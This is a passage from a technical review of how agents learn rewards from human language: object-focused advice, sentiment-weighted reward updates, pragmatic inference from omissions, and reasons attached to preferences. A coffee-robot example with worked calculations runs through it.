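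Krening and colleagues also report that adding warnings to advice roughly doubled the reward. They credit both the warnings and adding up values across objects, so it isn't clear how much the warnings contributed by themselves.

### The task's reward has the last word

In all these experiments, the game's own reward corrected the bad advice. The researchers had already programmed that reward function, so the agent did not learn one from anyone. People's explanations only helped it find a good policy sooner.

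Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent that always follows inaccurate advice will never learn the best policy. It can't discard only the inaccurate parts, because it would need to know the solution already to recognise them. Their agent therefore follows all stored advice with a probability that falls over time. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, still use this approach, with an initial probability of 80 per cent.

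The two methods differ from object-focused advice in how they decide where advice applies. Bignold and colleagues ask the person. When the person disagrees with the agent's next move, the program shows the current situation alongside the one that prompted the earlier advice, and the person names a difference that matters, which is easier than stating a complete rule from scratch. Liang and Cruz instead use a neural network to judge which situations are similar, and reuse advice only if the advice stored for similar situations mostly agrees. But the network learns to judge similarity from the behaviour of an agent that can already do the task, and the advisers in their tests were simulated. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) uses machine-translation techniques to produce advice for situations the agent has never seen.

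Letting advice expire causes a different problem if the task's reward leaves out something the person cares about. Krening and Feigh (2018) argue in *Newtonian Action Advice* that the agent may follow the person's instructions at first but eventually abandon them for whatever earns the most reward. The person may then feel ignored.

In one of their simulations, an agent has to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. The shortest path runs right beside the radiation, takes 10 steps and earns a reward of 102. A path that keeps away from the radiation takes 12 steps and earns 100. An agent that only maximises reward would eventually take the shorter path, however often someone told it to stay away from the radiation.

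Krening and Feigh's agent keeps each piece of advice until the person replaces it, and uses the task's reward only where it has no advice. Four instructions were enough to keep it on the safer path from the first attempt. In a separate experiment, 24 people without machine-learning expertise found this agent less frustrating than one that learned from praise and criticism, and better at doing the task as they intended. However, the advice consisted of just four words ("up", "down", "left" and "right"), while the other agent had to interpret free-form comments. The difference may be due more to the kind of input than to whether the agent kept the advice. And because these instructions refer to the agent's current position, the method does not solve the problem of learning from general remarks.

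### Turning a remark into a reward weight

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people say whatever they like and treat each remark as a noisy measurement of the reward weights. A program extracts the remark's sentiment, as a positive or negative number, and its *target*, the features the sentiment is about. The target depends on the form of feedback.

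| Form | Example and sentiment | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" (+17) | The features of what the learner just did |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" (+17) | The features of what it should have done |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" (−16) | The features the person named |

Only the descriptive form is state-independent. To find the targets of the other two forms, the program needs information about what the learner did or what was in the top left corner.

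The model then assumes that

sentiment = f · w + noise

where f lists how much of each feature is in the target, scaled so that the amounts add up to 1, and w is the list of reward weights. The noise follows a bell curve with a variance of 0.5. The learner's belief about each weight is also a bell curve, which starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25. This puts about 95 per cent of the belief between −10 and 10, the range of values in the game that Sumers and colleagues used.

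Suppose the teacher says "The light-blue squares are high valued", which has a sentiment of +13. The target is a single feature, so Bayes' rule gives

new variance = 1 / (1/25 + 1/0.5) = 0.49

new mean = 0.49 × (0/25 + 13/0.5) = 12.7

The learner now values light-blue squares at 12.7, wherever they appear. It didn't need to experiment or work out where the remark applies.

Praise is less precise. Suppose the learner has collected two pink squares and a yellow circle, and the teacher responds with "Keep it up excellent". The same calculation raises the weight of pink squares to 19.7 and yellow circles to 9.8, even if yellow circles are worthless and only the squares pleased the teacher. The learner needs praise or criticism for other combinations to work out which objects earned the praise.

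### How far to trust one remark

In the light-blue squares example, one remark moved the estimate 98 per cent of the way from 0 to 13. If the noise variance were 25 instead of 0.5, the remark would move the estimate only halfway, to 6.5, and leave a variance of 12.5. The learner would need 50 such remarks to reach 12.7.

The noise variance therefore sets how reliable the learner assumes the person to be, as β does for choices. A variance of 0.5 implies that the sentiment is almost always within 1.4 of the true weight. This can't be literally true here, because no object in the game was worth more than 10. Sumers and colleagues tested several values and kept the one that worked best. High trust makes sense in their game, where the teacher could see what every object was worth and the learner had only ten rounds. It would be riskier with a teacher who might be mistaken.

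The formula also handles contradictions badly, because the variance shrinks with every remark, whether or not the remarks agree. Suppose the teacher next makes a remark about light-blue squares with a sentiment of −13. The mean returns to 0 and the variance falls to 0.25. The learner is now more confident than before, but its estimate is that the squares are worth almost nothing, which the teacher never suggested.

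A learner can instead trust some remarks more than others. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an update of the same form, but the noise variance depends on how clearly the remark specifies a change. If a car is close to both a traffic cone and a puddle, "Stay away!" has less effect than "Stay away from cones". This doesn't help when a remark is clear but wrong.

### Teaching people and teaching programs

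To find out how people teach when they can say anything, Sumers and colleagues recruited 104 pairs for an online game. One player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. An object's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its shape determined how large the value was. Only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. Each round, the learner had eight seconds to collect objects, which was enough time to reach one corner of the screen. The teacher then sent messages.

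Each pair played ten rounds. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34 per cent and imperative feedback in 6 per cent, with some rounds containing more than one form. These shares are approximate because a program classified the messages. Imperative feedback may be more common in other tasks, since in this game it was easier to describe good objects than to spell out the best route.

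Teachers tended to describe the objects early on and switch to praise as the learner improved. When learners did badly in the sixth round, teachers returned to describing the objects. They therefore gave general explanations mostly when the learner knew least.

The researchers then built three artificial learners:

- **The literal learner** uses the regression as described above. It finds targets by looking for words such as "pink", "magenta" or "top left".
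- **The pragmatic learner** adds two rules, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers are brief and relevant. If a remark has no detectable sentiment, the learner assumes +15, so "pink circles" means that pink circles are good. After each update, it also makes a negative update, with a sentiment of −30, to all the features the teacher did not mention. Formal models of speakers derive such conclusions from how people choose their words, but here they are fixed rules.
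- **The neural network** predicts the weights directly from the teacher's words and the objects the learner collected. It trained on 388 rounds from the human games, which the researchers multiplied by swapping colours and shapes along with the words for them.

Another 148 people each taught one of these learners. The table shows the average score as a percentage of the best possible score. It also shows how the learners did when given recorded messages from the human games, which referred to another learner's behaviour.

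| Learner | Live teacher | Recorded messages |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The two pragmatic rules improved on the literal learner by an estimated 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 2.7 to 12.9). The advantage of a live teacher grew over successive rounds, as one would expect if teachers noticed and corrected the learner's mistakes.

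The pragmatic learner came close to the human score, but the comparison is imperfect. Human learners could see their score after every round, which gave them extra information about the rewards, though some of them ignored their teachers.

In another test, the pragmatic learner received random messages from many teachers and then played 100 new levels. It scored 58.2 when it learned only from descriptive feedback, 50.4 from only evaluative feedback and 31.7 from only imperative feedback. The two rules also helped most with descriptive feedback. In this game, descriptive feedback, which named no particular state, was therefore the most useful kind for a learner that could go beyond its literal content.

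### Where the reward route misreads people

The neural network failed on negative descriptions, such as a remark that a colour is bad. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to how rarely such descriptions appeared in the training data. The failure matters outside the game because many household rules, such as "Keep drinks away from electronics", are negative descriptions.

The pragmatic learner's rules could also fail on this remark, which contains no obviously positive or negative word. If the sentiment tool scores it as neutral, the first rule sets the score to +15, and the robot infers that it should carry drinks over electronics.

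The second rule relies on the fact that the learner in the game can ignore an object by not collecting it. Lowering the weight of an object the teacher didn't mention only makes the learner leave it alone. But the coffee robot can't avoid using time, because every trip takes some. If the owner mentions only the laptop, the rule makes the time weight more negative, so the robot gives speed more priority even though the owner said nothing about it.

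Matching words to features was easy in the game, because people use a small set of words for colours and shapes, but it is harder elsewhere. Abi Nader and colleagues asked 15 non-experts to use a steering wheel and spoken remarks to correct a simulated car. People said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the features in the car's reward, such as distance from cones. The car learned the intended weights more accurately from the remarks and steering together than from the remarks alone, even though the language model that interpreted the remarks had information about the steering.

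The feature list may also be wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* distinguishes three cases: the list may lack a feature that matters, include one that doesn't, or describe one at the wrong level, such as "laptops" when the person means all electronics. The regression can't fix any of these, because it only adjusts the weights of features already on the list.

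### One remark, two routes

Suppose the coffee robot's designers gave it a reward of −1 per unit of time and nothing else. The owner, whose real preferences are those in H1, says, "Keep drinks away from electronics."

On the behaviour route, the robot assigns a temporary value of −2000 to moves that take the cup over the laptop, so it uses path B until that value expires. Then it goes back to path A, which is better by 1 under the only reward it has, and carries coffee over the laptop on every trip. If the designers had included the laptop in the reward, the robot would have ended up on path B even without the remark, which would only have got it there sooner.

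Another weakness of warnings under this approach is that following one doesn't show the agent what the action would lead to, as following advice to do something does. When the warning expires, the robot has no experience of carrying the cup over the laptop, except from random moves. If the Q-value for doing so is still 0, which is higher than the −4 it has learned for path B, the robot will try it. This is harmless in a video game but could ruin a real laptop.

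On the reward route, the robot gives the laptop a negative weight, which stays until a later remark changes it. Path B is better wherever the laptop stands. But the size of the weight depends on how strongly the owner's words express disapproval. If the remark has a sentiment of −13, the laptop weight becomes −12.7, and the robot will accept a detour of up to 12.7 time units to avoid a risk for which the owner would accept a detour of at most 2. Sumers and colleagues chose the scale of their sentiment scores to suit their game, so each new task needs its own scale. A safer option is to learn only the sign of the weight from the remark, and its size from comparisons or demonstrations.

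| | Behaviour route | Reward route |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers must supply | A correct reward, objects and actions | Features, and a way to match words to them |
| What the agent needs to do | Try the advice in many positions | Plan with the new weights |
| What corrects a wrong remark | The task's reward | Later feedback from the person |
| Characteristic failure | Drops good advice that the reward doesn't support | Keeps a remark that was mistaken or misread |

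The behaviour route therefore works better for games and other tasks with a reliable score, where people know useful tricks but may be wrong about them. The reward route works better for personal preferences, where there is no score and the person is the main authority.

Some explanations include both an action and the reason for it. One of the Mario players said, "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life." The first half pairs an object with an action, and object-focused advice can use only this half. The second half gives the reason for the action. Krening and colleagues suggest that a future agent could turn such reasons into rewards, in this case a negative reward for losing a life.

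## What can be inferred from what a teacher says and leaves out?

Suppose an owner tells the coffee robot to keep drinks away from electronics but doesn't mention speed. The robot could conclude that speed doesn't matter, or it could conclude nothing about speed. The sentiment learner that Sumers and colleagues built handled such omissions with a fixed rule. A more flexible option is *pragmatic inference*, which means drawing conclusions from a speaker's choice of some words over others.

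### Why a short sentence can carry extra information

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, describe the standard framework, which has three roles:

- The *literal listener* knows only what the words mean. This listener rules out whatever would make the sentence false.
- The *speaker* knows the truth and tends to choose sentences that would lead a literal listener to it.
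- The *pragmatic listener* uses Bayes' rule to work back from the sentence to what the speaker probably had in mind.

In symbols:

P(sentence | truth) is proportional to (literal listener's probability of the truth)^β

P(truth | sentence) is proportional to P(sentence | truth) × P(truth)

As in the Boltzmann model, β sets how reliably the speaker picks the better option, which here is the more informative sentence.

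Suppose that either only the laptop matters to the owner, or the laptop and speed both matter, with even odds. "Avoid the laptop" is true in both cases. "Avoid the laptop and be quick" is true only if both matter. With a β of 1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A literal listener who hears the short sentence gives each case a probability of 0.5. One who hears the long sentence is certain that both matter.
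2. If only the laptop matters, the short sentence is the only true one, so the owner always uses it. If both matter, the short sentence scores 0.5 and the long one scores 1, so the owner uses the short one a third of the time.
3. After the short sentence, the probability that only the laptop matters is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75.

With a β of 3, the answer is 0.90. It is lower if long sentences take effort, which *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) includes in its model of the speaker. If this effort halves the weight of the long sentence, the answer is 0.67.

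But if the owner would never think to mention speed, they are certain to say only "avoid the laptop" in both cases, and the right answer is 0.5. We cannot tell from those words which kind of owner is speaking.

People make this kind of adjustment for each other. Goodman and Stuhlmüller told 50 participants about Laura, who has received three letters that almost always contain checks. Laura reports how many letters she has looked at and adds that some of them have checks inside. Participants then divided $100 between the possible numbers of checks. If she had looked at all three letters, they bet much less on three checks than on two, because she would otherwise have said "all". If she had looked at only one or two, the difference disappeared. (This analysis left out trials where participants doubted that Laura's knowledge matched what she had looked at.)

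*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews a similar effect. People who hear "pick up the tall cup" usually infer that there is also a short one. They don't seem to infer this when the speaker has a reported language impairment and keeps adding needless detail, presumably because they no longer believe the speaker chose "tall" for a reason.

### Instructions and descriptions

A helpful teacher may care more about what the learner will do than about giving the learner true beliefs. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) bases its model of the speaker on this idea. Its setting is a *contextual bandit*, a series of choices in which the available options change each time and no choice affects the next.

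In their version, a tourist visits patches of mushrooms and picks one mushroom from each. There are nine kinds, and each patch has three of them. A mushroom's reward is the value of its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) plus the value of its texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). A guide who knows these values can see the first patch but not the later ones, and is allowed to say one thing.

An *instruction* names a mushroom to take. A literal tourist takes it if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A *description* gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2", and the tourist applies it in every patch. The guide chooses what to say by its total effect:

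value = reward in the visible patch + (H − 1) × average reward in an unknown patch

Here H is the *horizon*, the number of patches the tourist will visit.

Suppose the visible patch holds a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). Under Sumers and colleagues' model of the tourist, three possible remarks have these expected totals:

| Remark | 1 patch | 3 patches | 10 patches |
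|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.5 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.7 | 1.9 | 10.8 |

The instruction works perfectly for the visible patch, but only a third of new patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and in the rest the tourist has to guess. About 76 per cent of patches contain something green, so the description of green is the most useful over ten patches, although it doesn't help in the first. Sumers and colleagues found the same shift across all 84 possible starting patches. Instructions become more valuable when a patch offers more mushrooms, because one description may no longer be enough to identify the best one.

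For the same reason, "Keep drinks away from electronics" is more useful than "turn left" if the coffee robot will cross many tables alone.

### How far ahead was the speaker thinking?

A pragmatic listener infers which feature values would have made the guide's remark helpful. The tourist can therefore treat "Take the spotted red one" as evidence about the value of spots and of red, and use it in patches where that mushroom doesn't grow.

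How much a listener can infer from an instruction depends on the guide's horizon, which is the number of patches the guide had in mind. If the guide was thinking only about the visible patch, the instruction means that this mushroom is better than the other two, but if the guide had ten patches in mind, it means that the mushroom is good in general. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which listeners who assumed too long a horizon generalised too far and did worse than literal listeners.

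Their solution is to infer the horizon and the feature values w together:

P(w | remark, patch) is proportional to the sum over H of P(remark | w, patch, H) × P(H) × P(w)

Guides tend to give instructions when their horizon is short and descriptions when it is long, so an instruction is a sign that the guide was thinking about the visible patch.

To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches, by choosing an instruction or a description from menus, for a total of 2,772 remarks. As predicted, guides favoured instructions for tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions for those with two or four.

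The researchers then gave these remarks to several artificial listeners. The table shows the average reward each listener would earn in a new patch, out of a possible 1.75, and its regret over 25 choices if it keeps learning from the rewards it receives.

| Listener | Reward in a new patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
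| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring the horizon worked about as well as knowing it. It gave slightly higher rewards in new patches, probably because people did not follow the model exactly even when the researchers set their horizon. The literal listener did badly partly because it followed instructions too rigidly. In 57 per cent of the instructions, the guide named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall, and the literal listener kept taking it even after finding better ones.

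Compared with literal listening, pragmatic inference raised the reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. In the model, guides exaggerate if that would steer the tourist better, for example by calling spots +2 when they are worth +1, so a stated value is only a rough indication of the true one. But the participants almost always told the truth. In the earlier game with coloured shapes, by contrast, the pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions, perhaps because people leave more unsaid in free-form remarks than when they give an exact number.

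This experiment therefore gives little reason to infer more from state-independent explanations than they literally say. It also made the guides' task easier by letting them look up every feature's value at any time, so they had no chance to forget one.

### Asking which features decided the choice

Silence is easier to interpret when it follows a direct question. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks people to compare two options and then answer two kinds of question.

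One type of question asks the person to compare the options on each feature, such as "Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?" The reward model is trained to predict both these answers and the overall choice, with equal weight on the two. The other type asks which features were important for the decision. The method assumes that any feature the person leaves out was irrelevant, so it generates new training examples by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options while keeping the person's choice the same. If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single answer can produce up to 31 extra examples.

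Suppose the coffee robot's owner prefers path B and gives the laptop as the only reason.

| Example | Path over the laptop | Path around it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 time units | 4 time units | Around |
| Generated | 4 time units | 3 time units | Around |

Under H1, where time has a weight of −1, both verdicts are correct. But the time difference now favours each path once, so a time weight of zero fits the two examples best, whatever the laptop weight is. The robot would learn that speed doesn't matter, when the owner only meant that the laptop mattered more in this case. The feature comparisons guard against this, because the owner would also say that path A's time was better.

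Peng and colleagues considered letting the unmentioned features take any value, but chose the swapping version as more cautious. Allowing any value would treat those features as irrelevant in general, not just for this pair. In the coffee example, it would generate a case where the robot goes around the laptop in 30 time units instead of over it in 3, and record that the owner prefers the detour. Under H1, this is false for any detour of more than 2 units.

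They tested the method in three ways:

- **Simulated people** gave perfect answers about mushrooms with six features. The full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a standard Bradley-Terry reward model did. Its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, as one would expect of a method that treats silence as indifference.
- **Real descriptions** of flight preferences came from a dataset that *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) introduced. One reads "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features, and the full method again learned faster.
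- **Thirty-six online participants** answered 30 questions each about mushrooms, with 12 people for each type of question. The results matched the simulations. People who answered the full set of questions did not report significantly more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, though groups of 12 could easily miss a real difference.

In the mushroom study, participants worked from a reward function the researchers gave them. They could see which features mattered, so the study does not show what happens when people overlook something they care about.

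A wrong inference also does less damage if demonstrations can overrule it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to mark which parts of a robot's surroundings are relevant to an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". Training then penalises the reward model if its output changes when an unmarked part changes. Hwang and colleagues chose a penalty because deleting the unmarked parts would make the method too sensitive to mistakes in the marks. With a penalty, demonstrations can still teach the robot that an unmarked part matters. The method did up to 15 per cent better than earlier ones that combined language with demonstrations, while using up to 4.7 times less data.

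### Mistaking a person for a teacher

All these methods assume that the person is trying to be informative. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if this assumption is wrong for demonstrations, but the same logic applies to words.

In their example, a robot is certain that it may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. It observes a person taking the pavement. A *literal* person, who just wants to get somewhere, uses the pavement half the time even if the grass is allowed. A *pedagogic* person, who wants to teach the robot, would always walk on the grass if it were allowed, to show that it is.

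Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is literal, its belief rises to 2/3, and if it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain. Mistaking a teacher for a literal person therefore leaves the robot with too weak a belief, which more demonstrations can strengthen, while the opposite mistake can leave it certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Take any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, and let the pragmatic robot be one that assumes it has a teacher. The four combinations then rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

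1. Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot
2. Pedagogic person, literal robot
3. Literal person, literal robot
4. Literal person, pragmatic robot

The proof has three steps. With a pedagogic person, a pragmatic robot does at least as well as a literal one, because it is by definition the best response to that person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because teaching is by definition an improvement when the robot is literal. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because it is the best response to that person. It follows that a robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one does at least as well as a robot that makes the opposite mistake.

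Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. The experimenters told some participants that another person would learn from their route. As predicted, the pragmatic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. Unexpectedly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

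One reason is that people who try to teach don't all teach the way the pedagogic model predicts. The model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people's behaviour much better did not improve its conclusions. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want.

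Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* that a learner can learn faster if it considers that a helpful teacher picked each example from several candidates, rather than taking the examples literally. This only holds if the teacher actually picks examples that way.

### Does unmentioned mean unimportant?

What can be inferred from what non-experts say and leave out depends heavily on how they are asked. None of the five Mario players mentioned chasms when they explained the game freely. When Krening and colleagues asked for one action per object, three of the five gave advice about chasms, and all five did when given the survey.

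Suppose people mention an important feature with probability m and never mention an unimportant one. If a feature is equally likely to be either beforehand, the probability that it is unimportant given that they don't mention it is 1 / (2 − m). In the worked example, m was 2/3, so this probability was 0.75. If m is 0, as it was for chasms when people spoke freely, silence gives no information and the probability stays at 0.5. A checklist raises m, but it can also make people talk about things that don't matter. On the survey, participants gave advice even about objects they hadn't encountered in the game, so a mention there was weak evidence of importance.

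The theory can handle obvious omissions, such as the players' silence about steps, if the speaker and listener share the same expectations. Suppose the owner and the robot are both initially 90 per cent sure that speed matters, and the owner takes this into account. The robot will still be fairly sure of this after hearing the short sentence, so the owner gains little by adding "and be quick". The omission therefore lowers the robot's belief that speed matters only from 90 to 81 per cent. A robot without this background knowledge will conclude more strongly, and possibly wrongly, that speed doesn't matter.

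People also leave out things they don't know. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analysed 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that 56 per cent of first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. In one example, a user whose checkout page keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The user doesn't know that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The request logs contain this information. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52 per cent could also be inferred from the project itself.

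Current models often fail to infer what a teacher leaves out. When Liu and colleagues replaced full specifications with partial instructions, the success rates of eight frontier models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence helped but did not close the gap. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on unstated constraints such as privacy limits and catastrophic risks, and the best model passed 48.3 per cent of 205 scenarios.

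### Inferring the reason for the silence

The natural reply to Milli and Dragan is that the robot can infer whether it has a teacher along with the reward, as Sumers and colleagues' listener infers the horizon, instead of deciding in advance. Suppose the coffee robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to its owner being attentive, meaning that the owner considers speed when choosing what to say. After the owner says "avoid the laptop", the probability that only the laptop matters is 0.60. It would be 0.75 if the owner were certain to be attentive and 0.5 if the owner would never mention speed. If the owner has already left out something that turned out to matter, the robot should lower the probability that the owner is attentive to 0.25, which reduces the 0.60 to 0.55.

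This protects the robot from overconfidence, but only if the real reason for the silence is among those the robot considers. Sumers and colleagues' listener considers different horizons, but not the possibility that the speaker forgot, never knew, or thought the point too obvious to mention. The robot also needs some way to find out later what the owner left out. Otherwise it cannot tell whether an owner said little because they had few concerns or because they forgot to mention many of them.

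When silence is this ambiguous, the robot can ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that AI agents rarely asked for clarification when users left constraints unclear, and that they complied with those constraints less often. The robot can also weigh the possible gains and losses. Suppose the owner never mentions keeping the cup upright, and the robot could gain 1 unit of reward by tilting it. If the robot would lose 10 units for a spill, a 75 per cent chance that tilting is harmless still leaves an expected loss of 2.5 units. This is more than the 1 unit gained, so the robot should keep the cup upright. But it can make this calculation only if tilt is already one of its features.

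## Do reasons attached to a judgement teach more than the judgement alone?

A robot that isn't sure why its owner made a choice can ask for the reason. Suppose the coffee robot's owner watches two new trips, A and B, and prefers B, which stays farther from the laptop, moves more smoothly and takes a shorter route. The robot considers three hypotheses, in which the owner cares only about the laptop, only about smoothness or only about length. If B's reward is higher by 2 under each hypothesis, the Bradley-Terry model with a β of 1 always gives the choice a probability of 0.88, so the robot learns nothing about which hypothesis is true. More comparisons won't help as long as the three features improve and worsen together.

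Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people to compare two car trips and then to say which feature was most responsible for their preference. Their model of the second answer is another Boltzmann formula:

P(naming feature f) = exp(β × c(f)) / (sum of exp(β × c) over all features)

Here c(f) is the feature's weight multiplied by how much the two trips differ on it. If the owner cares only about the laptop, c is 2 for the laptop and 0 for the other two features, so the owner names the laptop with probability 0.79. Under either of the other hypotheses, that probability is 0.11. When the owner says "the laptop", the robot's belief that the owner cares only about the laptop therefore rises from 0.33 to 0.79.

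The formula uses only the size of the difference between the trips, not its direction, so the reason is still useful if the owner clicks on the wrong trip by accident. But this also means the robot can't detect when a reason contradicts the choice, as when someone picks the trip nearer the laptop and says they did it to protect the laptop.

Basu and colleagues had ten students each answer 20 comparisons without giving a reason and 20 with one, and learned a driving style from each set. The students then compared the two styles in ten new traffic scenes and chose the one learned with reasons 74 per cent of the time. In an earlier pilot with a few people, choices were also more accurate when a request for a reason followed, with a β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. This may be because the program picked pairs that differed on only a few features for these questions, which made them easier to compare.

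### When the reason is wrong

A false reason can be worse than no reason. Suppose the owner cares only about smoothness but says "the laptop" because it sounds more sensible. The probability the robot assigns to the owner's true preference then falls from 0.33 to 0.11. If the owner gives the same false reason three times, the odds of the laptop over smoothness reach about 400 to 1. To bring the odds back to even, the owner would have to choose correctly three times between trips where the smoother one passes closer to the laptop.

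Random reasons do less harm because they don't all mislead the robot in the same way. Basu and colleagues simulated people who always chose the right trip but picked their reasons at random, and the robot learned about as well as it did from comparisons alone.

Reasons that people invent afterwards are more likely to point in the same direction. Wu's test of choice blindness showed that people can give a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make, but it didn't show how often they misreport the reasons for their actual choices.

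Letting people say "I don't know" should reduce the number of invented reasons. In one of Basu and colleagues' simulations, this option raised the probability the robot assigned to weights near the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. But the probability fell to 0.23 when the robot also predicted which questions people would skip and used those predictions to choose what to ask. Basu and colleagues suspect that their rule for choosing questions, which is based only on information gained, works badly with this model of skipping.

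### Training a network to predict reasons

Basu and colleagues' method needs a linear reward with features that people can name. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons to train a neural network instead. A simulated robot must cross rough ground to a goal while avoiding obstacles. For each of 350 queries, a person watched two trips, chose one and ticked any reasons that applied, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

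The network takes measurements at each step, such as progress and distance from obstacles, and turns them into 256 internal numbers. One output converts these numbers into a reward for that step. The other averages them over the trip and predicts which reasons the person ticked. Training adjusts both outputs together to minimise

choice loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularisation

The choice loss is the usual cross-entropy loss. The regularisation term penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, and doesn't use the reasons.

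Nayak and colleagues trained four versions of the reward model, with and without each of the last two terms. They then trained robots on the task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three raters compared matched trips without knowing which robot had made them. The last column shows how often the raters preferred the robot in that row.

| Weight of learned reward | Reward model trained on | Distance from obstacles | Reached the goal | Raters' preference |
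|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Choices only | 1.82 | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Choices and reasons | 1.90 | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | Choices, regularised | 1.80 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | Choices and reasons, regularised | 1.99 | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Choices only | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Choices and reasons | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 0.2 | Choices, regularised | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | Choices and reasons, regularised | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

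At the lower weight, adding reasons to the plain choices nearly doubled the raters' preference, from 33.1 to 65.4 per cent. But regularisation without reasons reached 68.3 per cent, and the two together reached 67.2. These three figures differ by less than the raters differed from one another, so there is no sign that reasons helped once the model was regularised. At the higher weight, regularisation alone beat reasons alone by 15 percentage points.

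The results from the regularised versions make it more likely that reasons helped because the plain model was unstable than because they taught the model what people care about. The plain model had only about 315 comparisons to learn from, with the rest set aside for validation, and nothing limited the size of its rewards. Robots trained with it reached the goal about as often as robots trained on the task's reward alone, which did so 67.5 per cent of the time. Having to predict the reasons as well may have steadied the network, much as the penalty did. Shuffling the reasons among the queries and training again would test this. If the raters' preference stayed near 65 per cent, the content of the reasons would have contributed nothing.

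The network's design also makes this explanation plausible, because nothing in it ties the reward to the stated reason. Each output can use the internal numbers differently, so the network could predict "safe clearance" perfectly and still base the reward on smoothness. In Basu and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a reason is direct evidence about a weight.

The reasons may still have had some effect on safety. At both weights, the robot kept farthest from obstacles when training used reasons and regularisation together, though at the higher weight it reached the goal less often than with regularisation alone. The test scenes were new layouts of the same kind of terrain. Reasons should help most when features that occurred together in training no longer do, which this experiment was not designed to test.

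### Marking what mattered

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) includes a control that isolates the content of the explanation. In its method, EXPAND, a person labels an agent's action as good or bad and marks the parts of the image that matter. Someone who approves of a car's braking, for example, can mark the stop sign. The program makes several copies of the image with the unmarked parts blurred, and trains the agent to value each action the same in every copy.

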